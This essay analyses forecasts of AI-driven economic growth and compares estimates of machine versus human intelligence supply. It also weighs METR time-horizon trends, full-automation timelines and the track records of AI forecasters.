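### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate that requires. Becoming twice as rich takes average growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent. Because growth starts from about 2 per cent, it would have to rise well above these averages later in the period.

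Moll and Imas call growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They do not doubt the technology, and say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They also agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, because machines that replace workers remove the input that usually holds growth back. Their objection is that, in practice, it would require five things at once:

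- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on personal services or scarce physical goods.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first three conditions are persuasive, though the investment needed for the extreme scenario shows how demanding the third could be. The last is less clearly necessary, because that scenario reaches 15 per cent growth with almost no help from faster research. Sustaining such growth for a decade would probably require faster research. The conditions are also likely to be related. AI good enough to automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research too, so the chance of both is higher than the product of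 their separate chances. By comparison, five independent events with a 70 per cent chance each would all happen only 17 per cent of the time.

Moll and Imas say they are not making a forecast, and the baseline of 4 to 5 per cent is a judgement, not the output of a model. They have also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. That bet is easier to win than a bet on their main claim would be, because the main claim has a lower threshold and covers more years.

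### Where the spread comes from

Much of the disagreement about growth over the next ten years comes from different assumptions about how fast AI will be adopted. Aghion and Bunel's main estimate and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario both have AI doing 30 per cent of tasks. But Aghion and Bunel spread this adoption over a decade, which adds 0.68 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP). In the extreme scenario, most of the adoption happens after 2027, and TFP grows by 7.3 per cent in the last year.

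The saving on each task matters almost as much. Both this saving and the total gain in TFP are about twice as large in the extreme scenario as in Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Recent evidence conflicts more on the saving per task than on any other input, ranging from almost no time saved in some workplaces to four-fifths of the time in Claude conversations.

Forecasts beyond 2030 depend more on the work that machines can't do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, and people and equipment move slowly into the remaining human jobs, even perfect AI raises output by only about a fifth. That limit disappears if machines can eventually do those jobs too, including the physical ones. Growth then depends on how much of the extra output is invested in building machines and developing better ideas, and on how much each adds to output.

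## When will machines supply most of the increase in intelligence?

Machines can supply most of a year's increase in intelligence while people still do nearly all the thinking, because the human supply grows so slowly. Suppose people supply 100 units of intelligence and machines supply 0.1. The human supply grows 1 per cent a year, and the machine supply grows 2.6-fold:

| Year | Added by people | Added by machines | Machine share of the increase | Machine share of the total at year's end |
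|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.42 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 51% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 7.3 | 88% | 10% |
| 7 | 1.06 | 49 | 98% | 43% |
| 8 | 1.07 | 129 | 99% | 66% |

Machines supply most of the increase in intelligence in the third year and most of the total in the eighth. If the machine supply grows 4.6-fold a year, as the capacity to run AI agents recently has, this happens in the second and fifth years, respectively.

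The delay between the two crossings is

years between crossings = ln[(G−1)/g] / ln[G/(1+g)]

where G is the factor by which the machine supply multiplies each year and g is the growth rate of the human supply. With g at 1 per cent, the delay is 5.4 years if G is 2.6 and 3.9 years if G is 4.6. If better algorithms raise G to 14, it shrinks to 2.7 years. The starting amounts don't appear in the formula, because a smaller machine supply postpones both crossings equally.

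### How much the starting point matters

The dates of both crossings depend on the initial machine supply. Starting with a tenth of that supply delays both by about 2.4 years at 2.6-fold annual growth, and by 1.5 years at 4.6-fold annual growth.

| Machine supply at the start (people = 100) | Most of the increase / total at 2.6-fold growth | Most of the increase / total at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
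| 0.01 | Year 6 / year 10 | Year 4 / year 7 |
| 0.1 | Year 3 / year 8 | Year 2 / year 5 |
| 1 | Year 1 / year 5 | Year 1 / year 4 |
| 10 | Year 1 / year 3 | Year 1 / year 2 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million digital workers in October 2025. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so OpenAI's machines alone came to about 0.7 per cent of the human total. To supply most of a year's increase in intelligence, machines need to start the year at 0.6 per cent of the human total if they grow 2.6-fold that year, or 0.3 per cent if they grow 4.6-fold. By this rough count, they had already passed both thresholds, and at those growth rates they would come to supply most of the total intelligence between early 2029 and early 2031.

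But Epoch AI's estimate ranged from 400,000 to about 300 million digital workers. At the low end, machines would start to supply most of the increase between early 2027 and autumn 2028, and might not supply most of the total until 2034. At the high end, machines could already have supplied most of the total by the summer of 2026, which seems implausible given how little the economy has changed. The estimate also measures the chips' capacity rather than their actual use.

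### Tasks that machines can't do

Giving machine work a lower weight is one way to allow for tasks that AI can't do. If failures and checking make an hour of machine work worth only a tenth of an hour of human work, the effect is the same as starting with a tenth as many machines, and both crossings come 2.4 or 1.5 years later.

A fixed discount understates the problem if machines run out of suitable work. In the example with 2.6-fold growth, suppose the economy can use only half as much intelligence from machines as people supply, because the remaining work needs a person. Machines still provide most of the increase from the third year. They reach the limit in the seventh year, and after that their useful supply can grow only as fast as the economy's need for it, 1 per cent a year. Their share of the increase drops from 96 per cent to a third, and their share of the total never exceeds a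 third.

So machines could supply most of the increase in intelligence for a few years and then stop doing so. Whether they go on to supply most of the total depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks it can't yet do, and adding chips alone doesn't change that.

### Attempts to count the machine supply

A short essay, *Compute as People*, estimates when machines could match all the world's knowledge workers. It starts from METR's tests of AI on software and research tasks, in which about $80 of AI use did work that took people 13 hours. That is about $6 per hour of human work, which pays for half an hour on an H100 chip. At the end of 2024 the world had the equivalent of around 4 million H100s, enough to do the work of 8 million people, or just under 1 per cent of knowledge workers.

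The essay then assumes that the cost of running AI falls tenfold a year. Machines would go from 1 per cent of the knowledge workforce in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026 and 100 per cent in 2027, and would supply almost nine-tenths of the increase in the first year. A tenfold fall is reasonable for a fixed level of performance, but buyers have spent much of the saving on more capable models. The assumption that AI can do every white-collar task matters even more, and the essay makes it only to show that the world would be short of chips even then.

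Longer forecasts depend heavily on how much computing one AI worker needs. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that a company might use 2×10^29 calculations to train a single model by 2030. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could then perform about 2.3×10^22 calculations a second. At 10^15 a second for each worker, a common estimate for the human brain, they could run 23 million AI workers. If each token takes no more computing to produce than one from GPT-4 did, they could run about 6 billion. If the computing per token rises in proportion to the computing used for training, they could run fewer than 8,000. The last assumption looks the weakest, because the cost of running newer models has not risen nearly that fast. Without it, one company could still run anywhere from 2 per cent as many AI workers as the world has knowledge workers to six times as many.

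At least one earlier forecast of this kind was too low. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected OpenAI to be able to run about 3 million copies of its model at once by the time it trained GPT-5, each writing ten words a second. Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-5's output is 19 trillion tokens a day, which is what about 16 million copies would produce at that speed.

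*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares growth rates instead of totals, and only for research. It estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing used to run models grows 2.5-fold and efficiency grows tenfold. Human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. At those rates, machines supply most of the increase once they do 0.17 per cent as much research as people, and they overtake people two years later. The calculation assumes that AI can do research as a person does, and the extra effort might not help much in fields where experiments limit the speed of progress.

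### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts decades ago, using only the speed of computers and an estimate of the speed of the brain. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that the brain does about 10^13 calculations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Both happened sooner than he expected, with a supercomputer passing that speed by 2002 and graphics cards costing around $700 in 2017.

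Kurzweil, an inventor, used a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^16 calculations a second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. This was too optimistic, since $1,000 spent on a graphics card in 2020 bought roughly 1/200 as much at standard precision.

Kurzweil also expected the world's computers to match the combined capacity of all human brains, about 10^26 calculations a second, in the early 2030s. So far, that forecast looks much more accurate. Four million H100s perform about 4×10^21 calculations a second. If the stock grows from that level at the end of 2024 by 3.3-fold a year, its recent rate, it will reach 10^26 in 2033. At 2.5-fold a year, it would do so around the end of 2035.

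If each brain is counted at the lower estimate of 10^15, the population of eight billion grows 1 per cent a year, and chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, chips would add more capacity than newborn brains for the first time in 2027. Chips would match the capacity of all brains in 2031.

These hardware forecasts are accurate to within a decade or so, which is good for such long-range predictions. But they are little help in predicting what the machines can do. In 2017, a $700 graphics card matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, yet nobody could make it hold a sensible conversation. To learn how much human work machines can take over, people have to test them on that work.

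### How long a task can AI finish?

METR does this with what it calls the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person:

1. METR times skilled people on each task, or estimates the time if it can't measure it.
2. It has an AI model try the same tasks and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length.
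4. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve gives it an even chance.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. It may finish in minutes.

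The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled around every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year (METR, 2026).

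If task length keeps growing at the recent pace from 27 hours, then by about September 2027 models will have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a working month, and by autumn 2028 tasks that take a working year. At the older pace, they will reach tasks that take a working year in mid-2030.

The time horizon affects how much machines can usefully do. It doesn't measure an amount of intelligence, so it can't replace the machine supply in the crossing calculation. If a model can handle only an hour's work, a person has to divide up the project and join the pieces. With a horizon of several months, models running on the same number of chips could take over whole projects, and far more of what they can produce would be useful.

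### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's long tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Models do worse in METR's tests of judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Kinniment and colleagues do see progress on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast it is. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

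The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises with length for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past that range.

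Human completion times for the longest tasks are often guesses. In METR's January 2026 revision, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

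At one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor of 2.3 shifts dates by only a little more than four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would also distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people.

A bigger worry is that work inside companies is messier than any benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimate for the same model is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes.

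Part of this gap arises because Naam estimates the benchmark side by extrapolating from Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50 per cent success, and the horizon for 80 per cent success is usually several times shorter. If the 80 per cent horizon were about six hours, the gap would fall from 133-fold to 30-fold. As Naam acknowledges, some tasks inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone.

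Even so, a constant 30-fold gap would mean that AI at work trails AI on benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. If that continues, dates based on METR's trend are too early for most real work, possibly by many years. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they reflect ordinary work more closely than METR's tasks do.

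### When will machines be able to do everything?

Full automation would remove the limit on what machines can usefully do. Forecasts of when it will happen differ by almost a century, partly because the questions are worded differently. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests many researchers had no settled view of either date.

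People who study AI timelines closely generally forecast much earlier dates. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert.

The earliest dates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which would move the final stage to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly the second half of 2027 to late 2028.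 They also expected growth in computing and research staff to slow, which would delay the final stage further unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

Full automation requires much more than machines supplying most of the increase in intelligence. Even if Erdil is right about 2040, machines could by then have supplied most of the increase for well over a decade. Judging by the capacity figures, they may already supply most of it.

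### How good are the forecasters?

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

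| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
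| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics sooner than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median forecast was about 2054. Less than two years later, Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

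Todd gives two reasons for having predicted slower progress than occurred. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts assumed that it would slow about halfway back to the old trend. Todd also overlooked that scores tend to follow a steady curve, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. The machine share of the total is easy to misjudge in the same way. In the opening example, it rises by only one percentage point in the third year and by 23 points in the eighth, though the machine supply grows by the same factor in both years.

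Being right about the trend does not prevent errors either. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. The time horizon was 27 hours in November, so the original forecast looks fairly good, though METR's new tasks make the comparison rough.

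Another scorecard seems to contradict Todd. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

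Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the site selects the most prominent ones, which are likely to be bold. Still, the two records are consistent. The forecasts that proved too slow mostly concern test scores, mathematics and revenue, and three of the four that proved too fast concern AI's effects on jobs. Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Past errors are therefore a reason to expect AI's abilities, but not its effects on work, to arrive sooner than the typical forecast.

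### Why most of the value may come later, or never

Machines are much further from earning most of the income than from supplying most of the increase. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in $100 billion a year, about 0.2 per cent of the very roughly $55 trillion that the world's workers earn. If that revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would match today's wages in about four years. But customers would then be paying two companies as much as all workers now earn, so growth would have to slow long before then unless AI replaced a large part of the payroll or made the economy much bigger.

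The task model of Aghion and colleagues shows what machines would need to achieve. If tasks are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, machines earn more than people only when

b/(1−b) > √(M/H)

where b is the automation share and M/H is the ratio of machine to human supply. When the two supplies are equal, machines must do more than half of all tasks. When machines supply 100 times as much as people, they must do 91 per cent of tasks, and at 10,000 times they must do 99 per cent.

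If the machine supply of intelligence grows 2.6-fold a year, the ratio of machine to human supply (M/H) rises from 1 to 100 in about five years. To keep half the income, machines would have to go from doing half of all tasks to doing 91 per cent in that time. If customers and laws permanently reserved a tenth of tasks for people, perhaps including the work of judges, priests and nannies, machines could earn most of the income for a while, but would earn less than half once they supplied more than 81 times as much as people.

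If tasks are substitutes with an elasticity of 2, the condition becomes

b/(1−b) × M/H > 1

Even machines that did only a tenth of tasks would then earn most of the income once they supplied nine times as much intelligence as people. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that happens a little over two years after they supply most of the total. Machines could therefore supply most of the value soon after they supply most of the total, many years later, or never, depending on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

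Falling prices could also slow the growth of the machine supply. Companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for what the chips do. If each unit of machine intelligence earns less and less because the tasks left to people limit overall output, investors have less reason to fund the next 2.6-fold increase. With less investment, the machine supply would take longer to outgrow the human supply.

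Even very rapid adoption might not be enough by 2030. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, labour's share of income in 2030 is about 15 percentage points lower than it would be without AI. If AI's owners received all 15 points, they would earn only about a third as much as workers.
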